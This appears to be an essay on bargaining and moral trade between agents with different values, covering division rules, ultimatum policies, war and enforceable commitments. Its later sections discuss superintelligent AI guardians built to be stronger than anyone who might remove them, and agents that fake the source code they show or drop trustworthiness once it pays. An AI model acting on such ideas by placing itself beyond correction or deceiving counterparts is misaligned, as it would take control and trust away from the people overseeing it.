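So far Ada and Ben have exchanged resources that each then uses alone. They might do better by finding a use that serves both, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise. For an agent that values staples and another that values paperclips, Tomasik suggests a staple with room for paperclips inside it.

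Suppose Ada and Ben put all 100 galaxies to a joint use, and each considers a galaxy used this way 90 per cent as good as one devoted entirely to their own purpose. Both then get 90, compared with 50 if they keep their halves separate. If the joint use is only 40 per cent as good, both get 40 and would be better off keeping their halves separate. With two equal owners and linear values, a joint use has to be more than half as good as each owner's favourite use to improve on separate halves. If it were fully as good for both, each would get twice as much, which is the most they could both gain.

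### Why two linear views may gain little

These opportunities may become rarer as people get richer. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor expect people with diminishing values to trade away most of their resources to people with linear ones, partly because people with diminishing values are less willing to accept risky claims far from Earth. Individuals may also act more on linear values as they get richer. Someone who wants a comfortable life and as many art installations as possible will spend almost any further wealth on art once the comfortable life is paid for. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that bargaining now could give such people most of what they want using fairly few resources, whereas later they may be harder to satisfy.

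They argue that two groups are especially unlikely to gain from trade if both have linear values and care about the distant future as much as the present. Such groups are equally patient, so they can't gain by trading resources now for resources later, and neither will give up resources to reduce risk. If they also don't care where their galaxies are, they can gain only if they need different materials or find a hybrid good that both value. But each group probably has a very particular idea of the best use of a galaxy. One might want whatever arrangement of matter produces the most bliss per unit of energy, and any change that also produces wisdom would probably reduce the bliss.

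The strength of this argument depends on how quickly value falls as a galaxy's use moves away from the ideal. A group should compromise if accommodating the other loses it only a tenth of the value, but not if it loses nine tenths. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the loss to be large, because advanced technology would let each group pursue its exact ideal. Nobody yet knows the most efficient use of a galaxy on any of these views, so this is only a reasonable guess. Agents that need different materials, such as Tomasik's, could still trade.

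Groups with similar values may gain less from trade than groups with very different ones. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Claudia can probably find an arrangement that serves them both, such as a temple in a protected forest, but Annie and Bob can't, because they agree that nobody can worship two gods at once. Two utilitarians may also agree that only happiness matters and still want completely different things, if they disagree about which experiences are happiest or which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

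Trade can also add little because the agents' values are so similar that each is nearly satisfied with the original division. If Annie thought worship of Bob's god was 90 per cent as good as worship of her own, an equal split of 100 galaxies would be worth 95 to her, and no trade could add more than 5. A group that gains little from trade may therefore be nearly satisfied, or it may have lost half of what it wanted.

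### Paying for what everyone values a little

To give people a hundred times what they could get alone, a hybrid good would have to be nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems at once, which is unlikely. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor describe a kind of moral trade that becomes more rewarding as more people join. It depends on moral public goods, which many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for them, such as an end to poverty in distant countries.

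In one thought experiment, a million people own a galaxy each. They can use it to run simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or to make "consensium", which is something they all value, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Everyone has linear values and cares a thousand times as much about their own simulations as about the same amount of consensium.

Without trade, each person spends everything on simulations and gets a value of 1. If they all switch to consensium, there are a million galaxies of it, each worth a thousandth as much to every person as a galaxy of their own simulations, so everyone gets 1,000. Two people like Ada and Ben would gain from such a switch only if each valued the shared good more than half as much as their own purpose, but in a group of a million, valuing it more than a millionth as much is enough.

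A fuller version of the model adds basic goods such as food and shelter, which have diminishing value. A person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is what they spend on their own basic goods, y is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and g is what the whole world spends on consensium. There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion to spend.

| Who controls the money | Basic goods | Simulations of oneself | Consensium |
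|---|---|---|---|
| one person | $400 | all the rest | nothing |
| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

A person acting alone gets 0.025 from another dollar of simulations and five billion times less from another dollar of consensium, so he buys no consensium. But if all 10 billion people each spend another dollar on consensium, each of them gets 0.05, twice what the simulations would give. They then each spend $100 on basic goods and their remaining $9,900 on consensium. With fewer than 5 billion people, consensium would not be worth buying. Davidson and colleagues find it plausible that people will value their personal projects only a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, in which case much smaller groups might be enough, but they are very uncertain.

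However, each person would rather leave the contributing to others. If one of the million galaxy owners keeps her galaxy for simulations while everyone else makes consensium, she gains 1 and loses only 0.001, for a total of 1,000.999. Everyone else has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, they are back at 1 each. Forethought traces the point to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help the poor provided everyone else did.

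Davidson and colleagues had hoped that advanced AI would allow people to solve this with voluntary contracts, but they now think that would be surprisingly hard. In an assurance contract, people promise to pay only if enough others sign. One stubborn or confused person can ruin a contract that requires everyone's signature, but if it requires only 90 per cent, people are tempted to leave the signing to others. Davidson and colleagues consider 1,000 people who value consensium 1 per cent as much as their own simulations. In the equilibrium where everyone is equally likely to sign, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value consensium 0.001 per cent as much, each would get $900 of benefit for every dollar paid, but the contract would almost never succeed.

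People might also change their values to avoid paying. Someone who expects such a contract could stop caring about the shared good so that nobody asks her to contribute, and let others fund what she originally wanted. If everyone does this, nobody pays. The organisers could commit in advance to asking everyone who had *ever* cared about the good, but people might then race to change their values before the organisers committed.

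For these reasons the authors prefer to spread power widely and have a government tax people for the shared goods they vote for. The government would have to be able to collect taxes across enormous distances, and it may tax people for things they don't value.

One possible way to avoid free-riding without a government depends on evidential decision theory, a disputed theory of rational choice. It recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the universe contains many agents who reason as Ada does, her choice is evidence of theirs even when she can't influence them, as in the prisoner's dilemma between agents who reason alike. She therefore can't expect to free-ride on them. Even a dictator would then have a reason to fund shared goods. The strength of that reason depends on how many of these agents share his moral values but not his personal ones,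 and the three authors disagree about that number.

Spreading power and coordinating won't help with every kind of preference. Many people now give a roughly fixed fraction of their income to charity, however much good each dollar does, so cheaper consensium wouldn't make them give more. If personal goods have diminishing value and people can't coordinate, spreading wealth can even reduce spending on shared goods, because one very rich person would run out of personal wants sooner than 10 billion people sharing the same wealth.

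People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. Suppose a nationalist values a dollar spent on his nation at a hundredth of a dollar spent on himself, and a dollar of consensium at a ten-thousandth. Joining a billion fellow nationalists multiplies the value of his dollar by 10 million, while joining all 10 billion people multiplies it by only 1 million. So he will choose his nation, even though everyone would have been willing to contribute to consensium. A group could also agree to fund something that outsiders consider worthless or harmful, such as the excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

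## Choosing a rule for sharing the gains

Trade can make both Ada and Ben better off, but they still have to decide how to divide the gains. Nash's solution is one rule for doing this. Economists have studied several others, and the rules give different divisions even in a simple case where Ada has linear values, Ben has square-root values and both get nothing if talks fail.

### Three rules, three divisions

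Let x be the fraction of the 100 galaxies that Ada gets. Her utility is x and Ben's is √(1 − x), so either of them would get a utility of 1 from having all the galaxies.

Nash's rule maximises the product x√(1 − x). The square of this product, x² − x³, peaks at the same point and is easier to differentiate. Its slope is 2x − 3x², which is zero when x = 2/3, so Ada gets 66.7 galaxies.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. Here both could get at most 1, so the rule requires x = √(1 − x). Squaring gives x² + x − 1 = 0, so x is about 0.618, which is also the division that equalises their satisfaction.

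A third rule, the utilitarian one, maximises the sum of their utilities, x + √(1 − x). As Ada's share x grows, her utility rises at a rate of 1 and Ben's falls at a rate of 1/(2√(1 − x)). The sum is largest when these rates are equal, which happens when √(1 − x) = 1/2, so Ada gets three quarters of the galaxies and Ben a quarter.

Nash's rule also has a simple general formula. Suppose Ada's utility is x^a and Ben's is (1 − x)^b, where an exponent below 1 means diminishing values and a smaller one means that they diminish faster. The logarithm of the product is a ln x + b ln(1 − x), which peaks where a/x = b/(1 − x). Ada's share is therefore

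a/(a + b).

With a = 1 and b = 1/2, this is 2/3 again. The side whose values diminish more sharply gets less, so Ben would gain by passing for someone with linear values. The other two rules also favour Ada when Ben's values diminish. This is how many galaxies she gets if her own values stay linear:

| Ben's utility | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equally weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x | 50 | 50 | any division |
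| (1 − x)^(1/2) | 66.7 | 61.8 | 75 |
| (1 − x)^(1/4) | 80 | 72.4 | 84.3 |

Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, finds the same pattern without Nash's conditions. In his model, each side chooses how tough to be. A tougher side gets a larger share if talks succeed but makes them more likely to fail, and the side with the larger share has more to lose from failure. Two identical sides therefore end up equally tough and divide the good equally, but if one side dislikes risk more, it gets less.

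*Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution* (1982) describes an exception. Disliking risk can help a bargainer if the agreement might leave him worse off than no agreement. Suppose Ben already holds 25 galaxies and Ada wants him to stake them on a venture that yields 200 galaxies half the time and otherwise leaves them both with nothing. If his values were linear, Nash's rule would give him 125 of the 200. With square-root values he gets about 148, because Ada has to offer him more to make the gamble worth taking.

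### Options that nobody chooses

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule drops the last of Nash's four conditions, the one about agreements that become unavailable, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash defended this condition by arguing that two people who would settle on a certain bargain anyway should be willing to agree to rule out some of the others. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) gives the usual objection, that losing options can shift bargaining power but the condition stops the result from reflecting the shift.

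For example, suppose both agents have linear values, but Ben can't use more than 50 galaxies. Nash's rule still divides them 50–50. The most Ada could get is 100 and the most Ben could use is 50, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives her 66.7 and him 33.3. Ben gets almost 17 fewer galaxies than he would without the limit, even though neither rule would have given him more than 50.

That looks hard on Ben, but Nash's rule can also give an awkward result. Suppose Ada and Ben each value having all the galaxies at 100, and know of a joint use for them that is worth 75 to each. Both rules choose it. They then discover another joint use, worth 100 to Ada and 70 to Ben. They could each get about 77 by putting 77 per cent of the galaxies to the new use and giving Ben the rest. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses this split, but Nash's rule puts everything to the new use because 100 × 70 is the largest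 available product. Ben drops from 75 to 70, so he has a reason to prevent a discovery that could have benefited them both. Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement condition rules this out by requiring that an agent not lose from new options that leave the most its opponent could get unchanged.

Kıbrıs describes an argument for Nash's rule by the economist Eric van Damme, who imagined a game in which each side names a rule. If the rules disagree, the players remove every outcome that gives either side more than its own rule would, then apply both rules again to the outcomes that remain. If Ada names Nash's rule and Ben names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, her rule keeps giving her 66.7 galaxies, while his gives her 61.8 at first, then 64.4, then 65.6, approaching 66.7. Van Damme proved that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both sides to name Nash's. But Nash's rule wins because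 its result stays the same when other options are removed, and anyone who rejects that condition has little reason to accept the game.

The choice between these two rules sometimes hardly matters. If Ada and Ben would otherwise fight a war that destroys nothing and that each has an even chance of winning, the divisions under the two rules differ by less than a twentieth of a galaxy.

### Comparing one side's utility with the other's

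The choice between either of them and the sum matters more, because the division that maximises the sum depends on the units in which each agent's utility is measured, even though changing the units doesn't change the agents' preferences. The calculation above gave both agents a utility of 1 for having everything. If Ada's utility is instead the number of galaxies she gets and Ben's is the square root of his number, maximising the sum leaves him with a quarter of a single galaxy. If both scales run from 0 to 1 but Ben's utility counts double, he gets all 100.

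With suitable weights, maximising the sum can give the same divisions as the other rules. Multiplying Ben's utility by about 1.15 gives Nash's division, and multiplying it by 1.24 gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky one. So agreeing to maximise a weighted sum does very little to determine the division until the parties agree on the weights.

Nash's rule doesn't need a common unit, as his example of barter shows. Bill and Jack swap small possessions such as a book, a pen and a knife, and the best exchange under the rule raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5. These numbers are on separate scales, so they don't show that Bill did better. If they were amounts of money and Bill and Jack could also pay each other in cash, each would gain 9. Bill would also keep his ball, which he values more than Jack does but gives up in the barter because he has no better way to compensate Jack.

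If the parties can compare their utilities, maximizing the sum sends resources where they do the most good. Nash's rule can't do this because it ignores the scale of each side's utility, so it can't take into account that a galaxy might save Ben's life but only amuse Ada. But maximizing the sum can leave a side worse off than if it had refused to bargain. If Ben had a 60 per cent chance of winning everything in a war, he would value the war as highly as getting 36 galaxies for certain, so he would reject the 25 that the equally weighted sum gives him.

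### Minorities and unequal power

A group's size or power can enter Nash's rule as an exponent. If Ada has weight p and Ben has weight 1 − p, the rule maximises

(uA − dA)^p (uB − dB)^(1−p).

Kıbrıs notes that this version keeps all of Nash's conditions except equal treatment of identical positions. If both sides have linear values and get nothing without a deal, each receives galaxies in proportion to its weight, so a minority with a tenth of the weight gets 10. A weighted sum would give the minority nothing, because each galaxy would add more to the sum if the majority got it. Diminishing values still reduce a side's share, so Ben, with his square-root values, would need twice Ada's weight to get half the galaxies.

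Philosophers have studied these weights for one person who is unsure which moral view is right. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats the views as bargainers, each weighted by the person's confidence in it. In one example, two views have different favourite options, and there is a compromise that each rates 70 per cent as good as its favourite. If neither view has more than 70 per cent of the weight, Nash's rule chooses the compromise. If one has 90 per cent, the rule mixes the compromise with that view's favourite, and the minority view gets about 23 per cent of the value of its own favourite. Maximising a weighted sum on the same scales would give it nothing.

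Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a similar approach. Their example is a donor torn between deworming pills for children abroad and soup kitchens at home. They think she should split her money in proportion to her confidence in each view. They also like that bargaining avoids "fanaticism", in which a view that the donor finds very improbable dominates a weighted sum because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, however, tentatively prefer at least one version of the weighted sum. They point out that moral views have no obvious disagreement point, since nothing in particular happens when two views in one person's head fail to agree.

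Ada and Ben do have a disagreement point, and it may already reflect their power. When Ada had a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 galaxies, Nash's rule with equal exponents gave her 66 galaxies. Exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 would give her 70, but this counts her military strength twice. Only some further advantage, such as greater patience, would justify giving her the larger exponent.

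Tomasik adds that the terms depend on what a side can offer as well as on its strength in a fight. Suppose an agent that values paperclips is twice as likely to win everything as one that values staples. If the staple-maker can fit paperclips inside its staples, it can ask for more than a third of the resources. If a galaxy of these staples also contains a quarter as many paperclips as a galaxy devoted to paperclips, Nash's rule gives the staple-maker 38.9 of 100 galaxies instead of 33.3, and the other agent still gets more paperclips than it would from two thirds of the galaxies.

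Weights also have to be set so that no one gains by copying themselves. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that splitting a view into two identical views, each with half the weight, changes nothing under Nash's rule. But if every copy got full weight, Ben would gain by copying himself, just as he would under equal shares per person.

### Refusing an unfair offer some of the time

Ada and Ben may sincerely disagree about which rule is fair. If she insists on the 66.7 galaxies that Nash's rule gives her and he insists on the 38.2 that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives him, their demands add up to almost 105 and both get nothing. But if Ben will accept anything better than nothing, Ada has no reason to stop at 66.7.

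In *Ultimatum Game*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) suggests a policy between these two. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. Yudkowsky's responder always accepts an offer he considers fair. He accepts an unfair one only with a probability low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it.

Suppose both agents have linear values, Ben thinks 50–50 is fair, and Ada proposes to keep 80 of 100 galaxies. If Ben accepts with probability p, Ada expects 80p galaxies. She does worse than the 50 she would get from a fair proposal if p is below 62.5 per cent, so Ben should accept with a probability below that. At 60 per cent, Ada expects 48 galaxies and Ben expects 12. The drawback is that the bargain fails four times in ten, leaving both with no galaxies.

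The same calculation for other proposals gives these limits:

| Ada keeps | Ben accepts with a probability just below | Ben then expects about | Average loss from failed bargains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83.3% | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 70 | 71.4% | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 55.6% | 5.6 | 44.4 |

Small disagreements therefore rarely prevent a deal. If Ben thinks Ada deserves 61.8 galaxies and she asks for 66.7, he can accept almost 93 per cent of the time.

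People also sometimes refuse unfair offers. In results Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted $5 out of $10 in 96 per cent of cases, $4 in 79 per cent and $3 in 45 per cent. On average, proposers would have made $4.80 by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4 and $3.15 by offering $3. The penalty for offering $3 is much harsher than Yudkowsky's rule requires, though he suggests it may make sense when some other responders accept low offers too readily.

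To set the probability of accepting, the responder has to know how much the proposer values a larger share. If Ben, who values galaxies by the square root of their number, proposes to keep 80, they are worth only 1.26 times as much to him as 50. Ada can therefore accept up to 79 per cent of the time without rewarding him for the unfair offer. If she overestimates how fast the value of extra galaxies diminishes for him, she'll accept too often and he'll gain by making it.

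Yudkowsky published an earlier version of the idea in 2013, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. He advised accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under a fair one. In the discussion, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side what the *other* side considers fair for it. Ada would then get 61.8 galaxies, Ben would get 33.3, and about 5 would go unused. No bargain fails under this rule, but each side's opinion affects only the other's share. Greedy agents lose something under Yudkowsky's rule. Under Armstrong's, Ada would lose nothing by declaring that Ben deserves 10 galaxies, so she could punish him or threaten to without hurting herself.

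A more basic objection is that the responder can be greedy too. A comment on *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers* imagines a responder who declares $8 out of $10 to be his fair share and applies the same formula. If Ben does this and Ada just maximises her own share, she has to give him 80 galaxies. Yudkowsky answers that she should randomise as well. If she offers Ben his 80 with a probability just under 62.5 per cent, and otherwise makes an offer he will refuse, he expects slightly less than the 50 he could have had by being reasonable. This discourages both sides from exaggerating, but it doesn't tell them what is fair, and if their honest opinions are far apart they will waste a great deal.

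The rule also assumes that a refusal is final. If Ben accepts an 80–20 proposal 60 per cent of the time and Ada can offer 50–50 whenever he refuses, she expects 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50, or 68 galaxies. The discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* suggests that Ben should turn down every early offer and randomise only over the last one. But Ada may have a good reason to improve her offer, such as learning that her alternatives are worse than she thought. Ben can't always tell this from a bargaining tactic, and if he refuses to reopen talks, he will miss some deals that would benefit them both.

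Finally, Ada has to believe that Ben will refuse. His refusal has the same weakness as the threats Schelling described, because refusing gains him nothing once she has made her offer. Yudkowsky imagines agents who can predict each other's reasoning, so Ben's policy affects which offer he gets. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived the rule from a formal theory of how such agents should choose. Agents who can't predict each other's reasoning need some other way to make their commitments believable.

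## Making agreements binding across distance and time

Once Ada and Ben have agreed on a division, each still has to believe that the other will keep to it. States face the same problem, because no court can enforce their treaties. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders go to war when both sides could avoid the losses of fighting by agreeing beforehand on a division that reflects their chances of winning.

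In his example, two sides dispute $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 50 − 20, or $30, to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, suppose Ada would win with probability p, and the war would cost the two sides cA and cB as fractions of the prize. If neither side minds risk, both prefer peace whenever Ada's share is between

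p − cA and p + cB.

Higher costs widen this range. The prize has to be divisible, but Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because the parties can pay each other compensation or take turns. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. He concludes that rational parties fight mainly because they hide information from each other or can't commit themselves to a deal.

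### Secrets and promises

If both sides are certain they will win, war is worth $80 to each of them, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Rational opponents who disagree this much should realise that the other side may know something they don't, and they could share what they know. But each gains by exaggerating. If Ada demanded less whenever Ben said he would fight, Ben would say so whether or not he meant it, so she learns nothing from hearing it. In July 1914 Germany's leaders discounted Russian warnings for this reason, and one of them predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A warning is informative only if someone who was bluffing would lose too much by giving it. Mobilising an army is a warning of this kind, but it can also start the war.

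Sharing a secret may also destroy its value. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved. It might have won concessions by explaining this to the Russians, but they would have had little reason to believe it, and a full explanation would have helped them prepare.

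Two sides that hide nothing from each other can still go to war if neither can trust the other's promises. Suppose Ada and Ben are dividing 100 galaxies, each would lose 20 by fighting, and whoever attacks first has a 75 per cent chance of winning all 100. Attacking first is then worth 55 galaxies on average, so each would need at least 55 to stay peaceful, and there aren't enough for both. If the chance of winning were 65 per cent, each would need only 45, and an equal split would hold. Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages seldom cause wars on their own, but they narrow the range of workable deals and so make other problems more dangerous.

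He considers shifts in power a more common cause. Suppose each of the 100 galaxies yields one unit of resources in each of ten ages, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. Ben has an even chance of winning in the first age, but Ada is growing faster, so from the second age his chance is only 10 per cent. A war costs each side 20 units. If Ben attacks at once, he expects 500 − 20, or 480. If he waits, Ada will offer him only what he could then get by fighting, which is 90 − 20, or 70. Even if she gives him all 100 units in the first age, he ends up with 170, so he attacks. An equal split in every age would have given each of them 500. Ada would promise it, but once she is strong she'll have no reason to keep her word.

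### Earl and Andy

Distance makes promises harder to enforce. In an example from Forethought, Earl lives on Earth and Andy lives in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy will run copies of Earl on his computers. Earl might give up a lot for this if, say, he wants copies of himself to survive a disaster in the Milky Way.

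Earl can't easily check that Andy is doing his part. From space, a computer running copies of Earl probably looks much like one running hedonium, which Andy would rather have. Even if Earl eventually learns that there are no copies, the news takes about 2 million years to reach him, and he will have been producing hedonium all that time. He can then stop, but he can't take back what Andy has already gained. Warning Andy's other trading partners may take even longer.

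The threat of ending the trade might still keep Andy honest if he is patient enough. Suppose he gains 2 a year from the hedonium and loses 1 a year by running the copies. He then gains 1 every year if he keeps the bargain, or 2 a year for 2 million years and nothing afterwards if he cheats. If he cares half as much about each million years as about the million before, the first 2 million years carry three quarters of the weight he gives to the whole future, so cheating is worth one and a half times as much to him as honesty. He does better by being honest only if his concern for the future takes more than 2 million years to halve.

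Theft is another problem. If someone conquers an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours may take millions of years to find out and respond. Each neighbour would also rather build up its own defences and leave the punishment to others.

### A guardian on every probe

Forethought's remedy, taken from the AI Futures Project's Space Governance Plan, is to have an enforcer already in place wherever people settle. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI called a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. The nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone in the colony the probe founded. It would monitor heavy industry and new AI systems, and no further probe could leave without a copy of it on board.

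The guardian would enforce a short universal code. Colonists would have to respect other people's property, and they could not do anything that might destroy the universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise they could govern themselves as they liked.

Earl and Andy could also ask the guardians to enforce their contract. The guardian in Andromeda would inspect Andy's computers and make him run the copies from the first day, and the guardian near Earth would do the same for Earl's hedonium. Guardians might also prevent the war between Ada and Ben. If a guardian will protect Ben's share once he is weak, he has much less reason to attack while he is strong.

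The first drawback Forethought acknowledges is that people might lock in a bad code. If the code forbids too much and is hard to change, it could prevent moral and social progress. If it forbids too little or is easy to change, somebody will find a way around it or alter it for their own purposes. Forethought suggests that legitimate authorities could send updates, for instance after a vote. But an update would take about 2 million years to reach Andromeda, and the guardian there would have to distinguish a genuine vote from a forged one.

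Identical guardians would also be dangerous because they would share any bug and have overwhelming power everywhere. Using several designs reduces this risk but makes it likelier that at least one design is faulty. Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every colony is in trouble. With 100 designs, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is flawed, though probably only a few colonies would be affected. Variety is therefore good protection against harms that stay local but poor protection against something like false vacuum decay, where a single failure would be enough. This hypothetical process would destroy everything in a bubble expanding at the speed of light.

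Guardians would also have to watch people closely, perhaps in every large industrial facility, which some would see as incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought suggests that the guardians could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other. This would limit the surveillance but leave nobody to prevent atrocities within a galaxy or enforce any contracts still in force.

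The essay leans against the plan unless there are strong guarantees that a guardian would enforce only the narrow code. It expects such guarantees to become possible. A mistake would be very hard to correct, though, because the guardian is meant to be stronger than anyone who might want to remove it.

### Becoming an agent that keeps its bargains

Without a guardian, Earl would have to rely on Andy's character. The philosopher David Gauthier argues that even a completely selfish agent has a reason to become trustworthy. In *The Incompleat Egoist* (The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, 1983), he describes a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each show heads or tails. They get $2 each if both show heads and $1 each if both show tails. If they differ, the one who shows tails wins $3 and the other loses $3. Two egoists both show tails and get $1 each.

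Now suppose players can see each other's dispositions. A conditional cooperator shows heads to people she expects to show heads, and tails to everyone else. She gets $2 when she meets another cooperator and $1 when she meets an egoist. An egoist gets only $1 whoever he meets, because cooperators recognise him and show tails. An egoist who could choose his disposition would therefore become a cooperator, which Gauthier calls "the egoist's last act as an egoist". The argument doesn't rely on reputation or later punishment, so it applies even to someone who plays the game only once.

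Real agents can't read each other perfectly. In later work, Gauthier calls the cooperator a constrained maximiser and the egoist a straightforward maximiser, and works out how well they have to recognise each other. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out the calculation. Let r be the share of cooperators in the population, p the probability that two cooperators recognise each other, and q the probability that an egoist recognises a cooperator and fools her. With the payoffs of the coin game, a cooperator expects

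1 + rp − 4(1 − r)q

dollars and an egoist expects 1 + 2rq. Cooperating pays better if

p/q > 2 + 4(1 − r)/r.

If half the population are cooperators, they have to recognise each other more than 6 times as often as egoists fool them. The ratio has to exceed about 2.4 if nine tenths are cooperators, and 38 if only one tenth are. The first few cooperators therefore need to be very good at telling cooperators from egoists. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, suggests that the argument may work only for a single agent joining a population that follows fixed rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, the proportion of cooperators, r, depends on what they all choose, so nobody can take it as given.

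People seem to reveal something of their intentions. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, assume that a player who decides to betray the other believes the other may detect the decision, perhaps because he looks guilty. This assumption lets them reproduce many patterns of human cooperation in experiments. But Earl can't see whether someone in another galaxy looks guilty.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that it can be rational to acquire a disposition like Gauthier's, but denies that this makes acting on the disposition rational. Suppose you are on a desert island with someone who keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make you his slave. You protect yourself by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he can see that you have changed. One day he has a lapse and threatens to blow you both up unless you give him a coconut. It was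 rational to become someone who would refuse, but in Parfit's view it would be irrational to refuse now and die.

Gauthier could reply that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is still good for you. On that view, you could hand over the coconut. But Parfit points out that this reply also undermines promises. Being trustworthy helps Andy while he negotiates with Earl. Once Earl has started making hedonium, Andy would do better to stop being trustworthy, at least long enough to break his promise.

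Parfit and Gauthier can therefore agree about what sort of agent Andy should become and still disagree about whether he'd be rational to keep the bargain. This matters to Earl if it affects what Andy will do. If Andy agrees with Parfit, he has a reason to get rid of his trustworthiness as soon as he no longer needs it, and 2 million years to try. Gauthier suggests that honesty, once adopted, may be impossible to give up, but he doesn't explain how an agent would acquire such a firm disposition. According to *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010), philosophers have doubted this part of his theory more than any other. An agent might acquire the disposition by changing its goals so that it values keeping the bargain for its own sake or, if it is a computer program, by writing the disposition into its code.

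### Showing the code

If two programs can read each other's code before they act, each can make its cooperation depend on what it reads. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe CliqueBot, a simple program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and neither programmer can gain by submitting something else. However, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this cooperation is very fragile. If one programmer adds a comment, which doesn't change what the program does, the two programs no longer match and both defect.

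A more robust program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Löb's theorem is a result in logic which states that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If there were a short enough proof of this, the program would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The limited-length version of the theorem then implies that such a proof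 exists, and the program finds it.

Programs can also simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually a simulated program cooperates outright and all the others follow. If the probability is 1 per cent, this takes about 100 levels of simulation on average.

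These programs can enforce a bargain, but they don't determine which bargain to make. Programs that read each other can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side more than it could guarantee alone, so Ada and Ben could write programs that enforce a 50–50 split or a 70–30 one. It can also be hard to predict what two programs will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) finds that some designs that look certain to betray each other in fact cooperate.

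Most agents will see only part of each other's workings. For example, someone may be able to question an AI model without seeing the numbers that determine its behaviour. In experiments, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much programs playing the prisoner's dilemma could learn about each other. The more the programs could learn, the more cooperation was possible in equilibrium.

All of this assumes that the code an agent shows is the code that will make its decision. In the discussion of *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a commenter argues that an agent could fake any source code it showed, and that more advanced agents would find it harder to prove their values to each other. Someone else replies that two such agents could build a new AI together in a place they both monitored and gradually hand their resources over to it. Neither would then have to trust a copy of the other's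 code.

The commenter is right that a file sent from Andromeda proves very little. Earl could verify every line and still not know whether Andy's computers were running it or whether Andy had other machines that could overrule them. Earl and Andy can avoid this problem by building and inspecting the machines together before Andy leaves, but Earl still needs some assurance that Andy won't build different ones when he arrives.

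Fearon's other problem is hidden information. Suppose Andy claims a larger share because he has a secret weapon, but showing it to Earl would make it useless. One suggestion is that Earl first bind himself to give Andy more if an agreed inspection confirms the claim. A sceptic answers that merely revealing that the weapon exists may weaken it. The secret might also be a way of cheating on commitments, in which case Earl would probably refuse to sign once he saw it.

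## Threats, and goals adopted to deflect them

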